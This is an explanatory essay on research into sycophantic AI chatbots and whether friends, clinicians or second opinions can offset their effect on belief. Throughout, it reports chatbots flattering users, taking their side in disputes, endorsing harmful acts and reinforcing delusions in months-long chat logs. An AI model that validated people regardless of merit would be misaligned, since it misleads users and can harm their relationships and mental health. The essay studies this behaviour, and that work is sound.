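# Whether friends, clinicians and second opinions can offset the effect of sycophantic AI on what people believe

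## What an outside check is and what it would have to offset

AI chatbots tend to agree with the people who use them, which researchers call sycophancy. Experiments show that sycophancy can shift people's judgment and raise their confidence. Most people who consult a chatbot could also ask a friend, a doctor or a second chatbot. Whether doing so would prevent or undo the effect on their beliefs is a separate question.

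In an ordinary case, a man quarrels with his sister over which of them should look after their father at weekends. That evening he describes the quarrel to a chatbot and asks whether he was in the right, and it says he was. He may then ring a friend who knows them both, or decide the matter is settled.

Conversations like this are common. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, cite a survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 had sought relationship advice from an AI. They also gave eleven AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had voted against the writer of every post, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of them on average. In Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), an automatic classifier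 found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of real conversations where people sought personal guidance from the company's own chatbot, and in 25% of those about relationships. The two studies counted different things, and Anthropic's sample, unlike the Reddit one, included plenty of people who deserved agreement.

Anthropic also found that 22% of people mentioned they had sought support elsewhere, from family, friends, professionals or digital sources. That is probably an undercount, since people can seek support elsewhere without mentioning it to a chatbot.

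### What counts as sycophancy

Sycophancy is an adviser's tendency to agree with or validate a person whether or not the agreement is warranted. The man with the sister may have been in the right, in which case the chatbot was correct to agree with him. Nobody can tell from its agreement alone whether it was sycophantic without knowing what it would have said if he had been in the wrong.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count only inappropriate agreement as sycophancy, meaning validation where the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose testing whether a knowledgeable, honest and objective adviser would have said something materially different. On their account, warmth and politeness are sycophantic only when they displace the adviser's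 own judgment. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, surveyed 106 experts, and 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems. But the experts disagreed about which behaviours qualify, especially softened criticism and a comforting tone. Ye and colleagues treat sycophancy as a pattern in a model's output and assume no motive behind it, whereas a sycophant in the dictionary sense flatters for gain.

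Agreeing with a person about facts is different from validating what they did or how they see it. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) gives an example of factual agreement in which a user believes that 18 − 12 is 5 and the model agrees. Cheng and colleagues use the term "social sycophancy" for affirming a person's actions, perspective and self-image, and they point out that a model can do this while contradicting the person's literal words. For example, when someone writes that they think they did something wrong, the model may reply that they did what was right for them.

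A reply can also validate a belief by taking it for granted, which Li and colleagues call premise endorsement. If the man asks how to get his sister to admit she was unfair, a reply offering three tactful phrasings implies that she was.

Most research on sycophancy concerns checkable errors. Of the 70 papers that Ye and colleagues reviewed, 44 dealt with open agreement with such errors and only 11 with open validation of feelings. Results for one kind do not carry over to the other. A benchmark built on factual rebuttals ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model tested, while a benchmark of social validation ranks it as the least. The difference also affects how much a friend can help. A friend can redo a subtraction, but no reference work covers a private quarrel, and what the friend knows of it may come mostly from the person who consulted the AI.

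### How training produces it

Developers train chatbots partly on human approval. People pick the reply they prefer from each pair they are shown, and the developer uses their choices to fit a reward model, a program that predicts those preferences. Further training then pushes the chatbot towards replies with a high predicted reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this training increases sycophancy. Even light training towards the reward will increase agreement with a person's false belief if, among the replies an untuned model might give, those that agree earn a higher reward on average than those that correct the person. The training amplifies a bias in the reward that comes from the people who compared the replies.

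Something close to this happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

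Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three large sets of human preferences and found that people more often preferred the more agreeable reply, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Much of that preference was for agreement that was appropriate, so it can't be put down simply to a liking for flattery. But on moral and interpersonal claims that their grader judged invalid, which matter for the quarrel, the margin rose to 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies, though it was slightly negative in a set built from annotators across five countries. They also found an effect unrelated to voting. Placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models, so a chatbot that knows the man well may be more likely to side with him.

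### Relying on advisers one cannot check

Asking for advice can still be sensible. Epistemic dependence means relying on someone else's judgment because one cannot check the matter oneself, and the philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that it is often rational. Suppose A has good evidence for a claim and B has none. If B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons, then B has good reasons to believe the claim too, even if B could never gather A's evidence and would not understand it. Hardwig thought that people who tried to work everything out for themselves would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs, because far more bears on those beliefs than anyone has time to learn.

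However, B's reasons are all about A. B has to suppose that A has done the necessary inquiry and is competent to do it, has no stake in the answer, speaks in good faith, and is not giving way to social pressure. Hardwig holds that B can properly refuse to defer if A has a stake in the answer, speaks in bad faith or gives way to pressure. He adds that these failings matter more to a layperson than to A's peers, who can detect them by testing A's arguments directly. A sycophantic adviser gives way to pressure from the person asking, whereas Hardwig was thinking of pressure from others in the expert's field.

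Hardwig thought a layperson could check on an expert to a limited extent by asking other experts. But the layperson then has to trust those experts about the first one, which lengthens the chain of trust without ending it. Someone who asks a friend whether a chatbot was right likewise has to make all the same assumptions about the friend.

The quarrel only partly fits Hardwig's account, which concerns matters of evidence, mostly ones that call for expertise. The man was there, so he knows more about the quarrel than any chatbot does, but he cannot easily check his own partiality. He wants an adviser for a detached view, which an adviser who favours whoever is asking cannot give.

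### What agreement is worth

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thought Hardwig had overstated how blind a layperson's trust must be. A layperson can learn something about an adviser's biases, track record and standing with other experts. Goldman used probability theory to work out how much an adviser's agreement should then count.

The calculation is easiest in odds. A person who thinks a claim is as likely true as false gives it odds of 1 to 1, a probability of 50%. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the old odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds.

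Suppose the man starts at even odds that he was in the right and asks an adviser who judges such quarrels correctly 80% of the time, whether the man was right or wrong. The adviser will tell him he was right with probability 0.8 if he was, and with probability 0.2 if he wasn't. A yes is therefore four times as likely if he was right as if he was wrong. After hearing one, his odds move to 4 to 1, and he should be 80% confident.

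Now suppose the adviser says yes to everybody. He would say yes whether the asker was right or wrong, so the ratio is 1, and the asker should be as confident as before he asked. Goldman calls such a source a "non-discriminating reflector". He had in mind a supposed expert who echoes another expert and so adds nothing to the first one's opinion; a sycophantic chatbot echoes the asker's own opinion. Goldman also showed that the echo need not be perfect. An adviser who agrees only 40% of the time still provides no evidence by agreeing, if that rate is the same whether the asker is right or wrong.

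| Adviser | Says yes if he was right | Says yes if he was wrong | Ratio of a yes | Confidence after a yes, from 50% | Confidence after a no, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct 80% of the time | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% | 20% |
| Leans towards the asker | 90% | 50% | 1.8 | 64% | 17% |
| Always agrees | 100% | 100% | 1 | 50% | never happens |

Actual chatbots are presumably near the middle row. The 50% in that row is close to what Cheng and colleagues measured on the Reddit posts, but the 90% is only an illustration. A yes from such an adviser is weak evidence, while a no is strong evidence because an adviser who leans towards the asker seldom says no without good reason.

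The error arises when someone mistakes an adviser from the bottom row for one from the top. The man then goes from 50% to 80% sure without learning anything. If he rephrases the question twice, gets two more yeses and counts each as new evidence, his odds rise to 16 to 1 and then 64 to 1, which makes him more than 98% sure. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes the same mechanism with examples instead of verdicts. The chatbot supplies examples chosen to fit the user's hypothesis, the user treats them as independent evidence, and the user becomes more confident without getting any closer to the truth. Apart from that assumption about the source, the user's reasoning can be faultless.

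Multiplying ratios in this way is valid only if the opinions are independent, meaning that once you know the truth, knowing one opinion doesn't help you predict the other. If two independent advisers are each right 80% of the time and both say yes, their agreement justifies odds of 16 to 1. If one copies the other, the odds should stay at 4 to 1. A friend who has read the chatbot's summary of the quarrel may be closer to copying the chatbot than the friend or the user realizes.

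### Outside checks and three ways to offset

An outside check is a person or source, other than the adviser that agreed with a belief, that could challenge it. A friend or relative may know both people in a dispute and remember their last quarrel, but may also want to keep the peace. Clinicians have training that friends lack and can judge whether a belief has become a symptom, but people have to reach them first, and Anthropic found users who had turned to its chatbot because they could not access or afford a professional. A second opinion can also come from a stranger, a specialist or a forum where people vote, none of whom has much reason to spare the person's feelings. Another AI model is the easiest check to get and is available at any hour, but it may also tend to agree with the user.

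Offsetting sycophancy can mean preventing, reversing or balancing the change in belief that it causes, and the same example shows how much these differ. The man's confidence that he was in the right has risen from 50% to 80% because of the AI's agreement, which was no evidence that he was. He now calls a friend who is right 80% of the time, and the friend tells him he was in the wrong.

If he still trusts the chatbot's answer after the call, the friend's no cancels the chatbot's yes and he returns to 50%. This is balancing, and it only partly corrects him, because the friend's opinion was his only real evidence and should have taken him down to 20%. In reversal, the call also leads him to disregard the chatbot's answer, so he reaches 20%. In prevention, he never gives the answer any weight, perhaps because he already knew how the chatbot tends to respond. He also ends at 20%, but he doesn't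 spend the evening at 80%, when he might have sent his sister a message he would regret.

The friend might also have agreed with him. Starting from even odds, one reliable opinion in his favour justifies 80% confidence, but if he still counts the chatbot's agreement as well, he will be 94% confident. An honest friend who agrees with him can therefore leave his excess confidence in place.

### Three views

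*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) describes a common worry that agreeable chatbots lack "epistemic friction", the resistance that other people in a shared social world ordinarily provide. If that is the problem, friends, relatives and clinicians can supply the friction, and the task is to keep them involved.

A second view is that an AI's agreement makes people want correction from others less, so they may never ask even a wise and frank friend. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants trusted the agreeing models more and were more willing to use them again.

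Others hold that only changing the chatbot will work. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) supports this view with a simulation in which even a user who reasons perfectly by the rules of probability risks a delusional spiral, where the user grows more confident in a false belief as user and chatbot reinforce each other over a long exchange. If perfect reasoning doesn't protect users, the remedy would have to start with the chatbot's replies.

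These views partly overlap, since someone could believe both that friends correct well and that people seldom ask them. They differ on three questions of fact. The first is whether the second opinion is independent. The case for relying on other people assumes that a friend or another model adds something the chatbot did not, and it is weaker if the friend hears only the man's version or the other model has the same bias. The second is how much weight people give to disagreement. Someone may give it less than it deserves, especially after repeated agreement, and then even an excellent check does little. The third is how often families and clinicians have managed to dislodge a delusion once it has taken hold. If they have often succeeded, that supports relying on other people even at a late stage. If they have mostly failed or arrived too late, the case for changing the chatbot is stronger.

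## What an agreeing chatbot does to belief when no one else is consulted

The further a chatbot has moved someone's beliefs, the more a friend or clinician would have to undo. Several research teams have tried to measure this shift, with differing results. In some experiments an agreeing chatbot shifted people's judgment a good deal, while in another it brought people who leaned opposite ways closer together. Much of the difference comes from what each team compared the agreeing chatbot with.

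### Confidence without progress

A chatbot can mislead someone without telling them they are right. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths consider a user who picks a hypothesis to explain some data and tells the chatbot about it, hoping to learn more.

An unbiased chatbot would draw its next example from the world, regardless of the user's hypothesis. The user then applies Bayes' rule, raising the probability of each hypothesis that made the example likely and lowering the rest. Over many examples, the probability concentrates on the hypothesis that best predicts what happens, which is the true one if the user has thought of it.

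A sycophantic chatbot picks examples to fit the user's hypothesis, and a user who doesn't suspect this updates just as they would if the examples hadn't been picked that way. Batista and Griffiths show that the average belief in each hypothesis across many such users stays where it started, so the group learns nothing. But each user keeps receiving examples chosen to fit one hypothesis and grows more confident in it.

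An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose the hidden rule for sets of three numbers is either "even numbers", which is correct, or the narrower "even numbers going up by two". A hundred sets fit the wide rule, and ten of those also fit the narrow one. A given set that fits both is ten times as likely under the narrow rule (1 in 10) as under the wide rule (1 in 100).

Suppose 100 users think the two rules equally likely, and half propose each. The 50 who propose the narrow rule all receive a set that fits it, and their confidence in it rises to 91%, or odds of 10 to 1. Of the 50 who propose the wide rule, 45 receive a set that the narrow rule forbids, so they rule out the narrow rule. The other five receive a set that fits both rules, and they too become 91% sure of the narrow rule. With 55 people at 91% and 45 at zero, average confidence in the narrow rule is still 50%. If the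 chatbot had ignored their guesses, 90 of the 100 would have ruled out the narrow rule after one example.

The average belief stays the same only if people propose each hypothesis in proportion to how likely they think it is. If everybody proposed their favourite, the average would move towards the favourite, whether or not it was true. This can happen even if nobody is vain or reasons badly, as in the simulation of delusional spirals by Kartik Chandra and colleagues.

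Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on a puzzle that psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to find the rule behind them. In this version, the rule was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants proposed a rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. Between rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 showed them a new set of three numbers. The researchers recruited 557 people, of whom 504 gave a final answer, and varied the model's instructions between groups.

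| What the chatbot showed | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Even numbers from a fixed random list | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Sets chosen to break the user's proposed rule | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Sets chosen to fit the user's proposed rule | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Whatever the model chose without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

Without special instructions, the model had much the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. People who saw the random sets found the rule five times as often, but about 70% of them still failed to find it. The main change was in their confidence, which fell by more than half the scale, while the confidence of people using the ordinary chatbot rose slightly.

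The random sets also did better than the sets chosen to contradict people. Batista and Griffiths did not plan to test that difference, and it may not hold outside a number game. If it does, a friend who automatically argues the other side will be less useful than one who doesn't know what the user hopes to hear.

Several features of the experiment call for caution about the size of these effects. Participants had no stake in the answer, and the median participant finished in 5.4 minutes. About 16% of the people shown random sets left without giving a final confidence rating, compared with about 2% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. The ones who left may have been the most confused. Counting all of them as failures would lower the discovery rate to roughly 25%, still about four times the rate with the ordinary chatbot. The experiment also had no group that worked without a chatbot,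 so it can't show whether people would have done better on their own.

### Being told one was in the right

In work published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues studied quarrels, where people have more to lose by admitting a mistake than they do on a question about even numbers.

Cheng and colleagues first compared the 11 models with human advisers, using the Reddit posts, 3,027 general requests for advice and 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work. On the requests for advice, people endorsed what the writer had done or planned 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher. The models also endorsed 47% of the harmful or dishonest acts. Overall, they report that the models affirmed users 49% more often than humans did. This is probably a difference in percentage points, because it matches the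 average of 48, 47 and the 51% on the Reddit posts. A ratio can't be calculated for the Reddit posts because the human rate was zero.

The researchers then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes in which Reddit voters had blamed the person who posted, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

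| Experiment | Feeling in the right, after agreement rather than criticism | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with tone varied (804 people) | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, with source label varied (801 people) | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own conflict, live chat (800 people) | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The last row is closest to the case of the man who quarrelled with his sister. On the seven-point scale, people whose chatbot agreed with them felt about one point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. The effects may be smaller than in the other rows because people had already made up their minds about their own quarrels. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute, and 75% of those the chatbot had criticised apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those it had agreed with.

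Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply they read and others that an AI had, although an AI had written all of the replies. Participants who thought they were reading an AI's reply trusted it less and rated it lower, but it changed their view of the dispute just as much. Telling people that they are talking to a machine is therefore unlikely to protect them. Talking to a friend may not help either if the friend simply takes their side, because agreement had the same effect when participants believed it came from a person.

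These experiments had no neutral group. Half the participants heard that they were right and half that they were wrong, so the difference between the groups combines the effect of agreement with the effect of criticism. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval. The results therefore show how much it matters which answer a person gets, but not how much worse off that person is than if they hadn't asked a chatbot at all.

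### Compared with no advice at all

Testing whether consulting an agreeable chatbot is worse than consulting nobody requires a control group that gets no advice on the subject. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) included one in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, which reports three experiments on political attitudes with 3,285 people. In the first, as described by Hedrih (2026) in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, 1,083 Americans talked briefly with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot told to affirm their views, another with one told to question them, and a third with one given no special instructions. The control group talked about owning cats and dogs. Participants rated their attitude to gun control, and their certainty about it, just before and just after the conversation.

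Compared with a conversation about pets, an affirming chatbot made political attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points, according to Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*. A questioning chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. GPT-4o without instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme, which surprised the researchers. The chatbots may have moved people only a few points in either direction because people had already heard most of the arguments about gun control.

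In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) looked well beyond politics, giving 1,510 American adults ten decisions each from a set of 30 that economists and other social scientists often study. These included sharing money with a stranger, estimating a tax bill and choosing how much to invest in a fund. Participants read about each decision and said which way they were leaning. In about a third of cases they then decided straight away, and in the rest they first talked with a chatbot for two and a half to four minutes. The researchers set up one version of the chatbot to resemble ChatGPT and told another to help people feel confident in the way they were leaning.

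The ChatGPT-like version was sycophantic by the researchers' measure, since 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the participant's leaning. With the extra instruction, 77% did. If such advice strengthens people's existing leanings, those who lean opposite ways should end up further apart.

Without a chatbot, the average choices of the two sides were about 1.03 standard deviations apart (a standard deviation measures how widely people's choices vary). Talking to the ChatGPT-like version narrowed that gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. The more sycophantic version left the gap roughly where it would have been with no conversation, so the extra agreement cancelled the benefit of the advice but didn't make people more extreme than if they had decided alone. Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 249 researchers to predict the outcome, and 82.3% expected the chatbot to widen the gap.

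The ChatGPT-like version was more sycophantic than 73.5% of the 102 other models to which the researchers sent the same opening messages, so unusual frankness doesn't explain the result. Participants also didn't want more agreement than that version gave. They rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again. Rathje and colleagues found that people preferred an affirming chatbot to a challenging one, so people may like some agreement but not want ever more of it.

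Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot's replies contained useful information and that people allowed for the flattery around it. On tasks with a correct answer, talking to the ChatGPT-like version improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. The two sides also drew closer when the chatbot stated more facts or gave a larger share of opposing arguments. People who used AI tools at least once a week moved further from their first leaning than others did. This would fit with experience having taught them to discount agreement, although frequent users may differ in other ways too.

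This fits Goldman's arithmetic, in which a yes from an adviser who tends to agree with the asker is still weak evidence. Listeners who allow for that bias are not misled, so a friend has nothing to offset. They are misled when they think the adviser is impartial, or when the chatbot is more biased than they are used to.

It is less clear that any of this applies to the man and his sister. A chatbot can provide information about taxes and investment funds that the person asking may not have, but its only information about the quarrel is what he has told it. His view of the quarrel is also much firmer than a leaning formed a minute earlier about a task on a screen. Conlon and Schwardmann found the same narrowing on moral decisions as on others, but the moral decisions were about things like giving money away or supporting a policy. None involved people judging how they had treated someone they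 knew.

### What the chatbot leaves out

Flattery seems to matter less than the selection of facts and arguments. Rathje and colleagues separated the two in their third experiment, with 1,183 people. The chatbots affirmed or challenged participants, some with facts about the issue and some without. When the chatbots supplied facts, people who had talked to the affirming one ended up more extreme than those who had talked to the challenging one. There was no such difference when the chatbots supplied no facts. Validation did make the conversation more enjoyable.

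The other experiments also suggest that the evidence and arguments a chatbot presents affect people more than its flattery or warmth. Batista and Griffiths had a fifth group whose chatbot was meant to make people feel intelligent and correct but had no instructions about which numbers to show. In that group 11.8% found the rule, about twice the share with the ordinary chatbot, though the groups were too small for this difference to be strong evidence. Cheng and colleagues rewrote their chatbot's replies in a warm, human style and in a flat, mechanical one. The style didn't change how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. They also noticed that agreeing replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, the share of supporting arguments predicted people's decisions better than flattery did.

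So a cooler tone from the chatbot would probably not have helped the man much. He needed to hear how the weekend looked to his sister, and a friend who knows her could have told him.

The doubt a chatbot fails to raise also seems to matter more than the confidence it adds. In the number puzzle, the ordinary chatbot raised confidence by about 5 points, while the random sets lowered it by 57. In the political experiments, affirming and questioning chatbots moved people about equally far in opposite directions, so roughly half the gap between the two groups was moderation that the affirmed group never received. If someone was wrong from the start, an outside check that only reversed the chatbot's effect would leave most of the error in place. To correct the rest, the check would also have to supply the objections the chatbot left out.

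### Minutes later, with nobody else to ask

In all of these four studies, participants faced the chatbot or its reply alone. They could not call a friend or consult a second source before giving their final answer, and the researchers did not test whether a friend could reverse the effect afterwards. Someone who gets a one-sided answer at home can at least mention it to another person.

The researchers also measured the effects almost immediately, usually within minutes of the conversation. A four-point shift in certainty might be gone by the next morning and need no offsetting, or it might grow as someone returns to the chatbot night after night. Experiments this short can't show which happens. A three-week study by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues is a rare attempt to follow people for longer, and its results on belief were null.

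### Conversations that lasted for months

Nobody could ethically run an experiment that tried to make people delusional, so the evidence on severe cases comes from records of conversations that had already gone wrong. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the chat logs of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm that they or their families connected with a chatbot. Some answered a public call for volunteers, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that AI has harmed them. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, and some users exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o.

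Moore and colleagues drew up 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might do, such as expressing a delusion or claiming to be conscious, and had another AI model apply them to every message. On a sample of 560 judgments, the model agreed with the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time. That is accurate enough to show broad patterns, but it leaves many mistakes.

The researchers found signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages, or more than 70% when averaged across participants. Both figures use a broad definition that includes summarising what the user has just said, as a good listener also does. Chatbots did this in 36.3% of their messages. More tellingly, 37.5% of their messages attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. About half of the participants had come to believe in pseudoscientific theories such as faster-than-light travel. All 19 participants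 treated the chatbot as sentient at some point, and one died by suicide.

In these logs, agreement and delusion occurred together. That alone doesn't show that the agreement contributed to the delusions, because a chatbot might only echo beliefs that would have developed anyway. People have also built delusions around radio and television, which cannot reply.

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) looked for influence between users and chatbots, in both directions, in 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people. They labelled each message as endorsing a delusion or not, then built a statistical model to predict each label from the earlier ones. In the model, every delusional message makes later ones more likely, by an amount that fades as the conversation goes on. This influence can run from user to chatbot, from chatbot to user, and from either party's messages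 to that party's own later ones.

The researchers then fitted the model again without the route from chatbot to user. Removing it made the model much less accurate, which should not have happened if chatbots merely echo their users. The standard test statistic for comparing the two versions was 2,988, and a value above about 16 would have been very unlikely to arise by chance.

Users influenced chatbots strongly but briefly, with half of the effect gone in about half a turn. Chatbots' influence on users started out much weaker but faded more slowly, and after about two turns it was the stronger of the two. On average, a chatbot's earlier delusional messages raised the odds of a delusional message from the user by a little under 50%, about as much as the user's own earlier delusional messages did. Chatbots' influence on themselves was the largest. On average, a chatbot's earlier messages endorsing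 a delusion roughly tripled the odds that its next message would be delusional.

That last result matters for friends and relatives because the chatbot may well continue as before if someone reopens the same conversation after a brother has talked them out of a belief. This is an inference from how persistent the chatbots were, since Mehta and colleagues did not study what happens after such an interruption.

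Mehta and colleagues tested for Granger causality, which means that one series of events helps to predict another beyond what the second series' own past can predict. This does not show that the first causes the second. A manic episode or a run of sleepless nights could produce bursts of delusional messages from the user that show up slightly earlier in the chatbot's side of the record. The labelling may also have contributed to the result, since the AI that judged each message also saw the three before it, and a wild claim from the chatbot could have affected its reading of the user's reply. The study modelled only endorsements of delusions, so its results leave open whether a chatbot that objected would have helped.

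Nineteen cases are enough to show that long exchanges of this kind happen and what they look like from one message to the next, but not how common they are. The cases came from people who had been harmed, who knew it or had relatives who knew it, and who were willing to share their private conversations. Moore and colleagues also left out logs that showed no sign of delusion, so there is no comparison with people who heard the same flattery for months and were not harmed. They had no clinical diagnoses either, and can't say how many of the 19 would have become unwell without a chatbot.

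The logs also can't show much about outside checks, because they record only what each person typed and what the chatbot replied. If a wife or a doctor objected at the time, the objection appears only if the user mentioned it, and then in the user's own words.

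## The case that other people can correct the error

Chat logs show little of what friends and relatives did, but psychologists were studying how people respond to disagreement long before chatbots existed, and much of what they found is encouraging. People often recognise a good objection that they would not have thought of themselves, and they usually believe a false claim less after someone corrects it.

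### Arguing alone and in company

In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), Mercier and Sperber offer a theory of why other people's objections should help. By reasoning they mean consciously weighing the reasons for a conclusion rather than reaching it by intuition. They argue that this ability evolved mainly for arguments, in which people try to persuade others and decide whether to be persuaded themselves.

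Mercier and Sperber expect people to be one-sided when they produce arguments, because someone who wants to persuade has little use for points on the other side. They expect people to be fairly accurate when they judge other people's arguments, because a listener who doesn't test what the speaker says risks being misled. On this theory, confirmation bias (the habit of seeking evidence for what one already believes) does limited harm in a real argument, because the other person presents the opposing case, but more harm when someone reasons alone.

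The man who quarrelled with his sister will probably think of reasons why he was right. Taking them to a chatbot seems like getting an outside view, but if the chatbot sides with him, his reasons have gained support without being challenged.

Good evidence supports both halves of the theory. When researchers gave people a few minutes to think about a question such as the causes of school failure, most defended their view without anticipating any counterarguments. But when researchers showed mock jurors a different verdict from the one they had reached, nearly all could find arguments against the alternative. In a 1979 experiment, students heard arguments for a new compulsory exam. Those who would have to sit it were much more influenced by strong arguments, such as data on what graduate schools preferred, than by weak ones.

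The most striking results come from Peter Wason's selection task. In a typical version, participants see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Many people choose E and 4, although nothing on the back of the 4 could break it.

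People working alone solve the Wason selection task about 10% of the time. Mercier and Sperber report that groups reached 80% in a 1998 study by David Moshman and Molly Geil. Later experiments found smaller but still large gains, from 9% to 50% in one and from 20% to 63% in another.

Transcripts of the discussions show that most people changed their answer only after someone had thoroughly convinced them that it was wrong, so most weren't simply copying whoever seemed cleverest. Copying also couldn't produce a figure as high as 80%, because if each person has a 10% chance of solving the puzzle alone, a group of five has only a 41% chance of including anyone who would. Many groups must have worked out an answer that none of their members had at the start. Mercier and Sperber describe groups doing this by keeping the correct parts of several partly mistaken answers.

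By the same arithmetic, a pair of people would include a solver only 19% of the time, so a phone call to one friend can't be expected to work as well as a discussion among five people.

Unlike a family quarrel, the selection task also has an answer that anyone can verify once it is explained. Even in logic, groups don't always have a clear advantage. Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso, in *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, asked 239 Argentinian undergraduates to judge whether conclusions followed from their premises. Groups did better than individuals overall, but not significantly better when the conclusion didn't follow, and noticing that is much of what the man needs from his friend.

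Some psychologists doubt the evolutionary part of the theory. Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, accepts that reasoning may have begun as argument but holds that people came to use it for reflection and important decisions. The case for outside checks doesn't depend on the evolutionary claim, only on the finding that people judge objections better than they produce them.

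### One ally against a group

A second person can also help without offering any argument. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch seated one student among six to eight others and asked each in turn which of three lines matched a fourth. People judging alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time. But the other students were working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer.

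*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) reports that 123 students went along with the group in 36.8% of the rounds in which the rest of the group gave a wrong answer, and about three quarters of the students did so at least once. Asch then varied who else was in the room.

| Who else answered | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| One person, who was wrong | 3.6% |
| Two people, both wrong | 13.6% |
| Three people, all wrong | 31.8% |
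| A full group, all wrong | 36.8% |
| A full group, with one partner who answered correctly | About a quarter as many |
| A full group, with one dissenter even more wrong than the rest | 9% |

One ally removed about three quarters of the group's influence. Students felt warmly towards this ally but denied that the ally was why they had stood firm. The last row is surprising because the dissenter there supported neither the student nor the correct answer. Apparently students needed only to see that someone could disagree.

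The effect depended on the partner continuing to side with the student. When the partner joined the majority after six rounds, the students' errors rose almost to the level of those who had never had a partner. Errors rose less when the partner left the room, supposedly for an appointment with the dean.

Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated Asch's basic experiment and found an error rate of 33%, or 25% when they paid for correct answers. Group pressure also influenced political opinions, with 38% of responses conforming. Asch's main result has therefore held up well, but the study did not test whether an ally relieves the pressure.

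On an optimistic reading, someone who half suspects that a chatbot is flattering them needs only one friend who suspects it too. But Asch's students had to answer aloud, and some of those who gave the wrong answer still thought the group was mistaken, so the partner may have changed what the students were willing to say more than what they believed.

The chatbot could also be the ally. Suppose the man's sister, wife and brother all think he behaved badly, and only the chatbot takes his side. He is in the position of Asch's student with a partner, except that the majority is right. Asch didn't study that case, but his results suggest that agreement from a single source could greatly weaken the family's influence, and the chatbot will probably remain available to him.

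### Correcting false claims

Research on misinformation tests offsetting more directly, because participants read something false and then see a correction. In *See something, say something* (2018), Leticia Bode and Emily Vraga showed people an imitation Facebook feed with a false claim about the Zika virus. Some participants then saw accurate stories that appeared to come from Facebook's software, while others saw accurate stories that appeared to come from fellow users. Both kinds of correction reduced false belief equally well.

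A later meta-analysis pooled 24 studies of health claims on social media, with 6,086 participants in total. On average, corrections reduced false belief by 0.40 standard deviations. This means that about 65% of people who saw no correction believed the claim more strongly than the average person who saw one. The true effect may be smaller, since researchers may have left disappointing results unpublished.

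Corrections of scientific claims have a similar effect, which Chan and Albarracin (2025) put at 0.39 in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*. Their earlier estimate was 0.11, too small to distinguish from no effect. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) had criticised that estimate in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* and complained that other researchers were citing it as proof that corrections fail.

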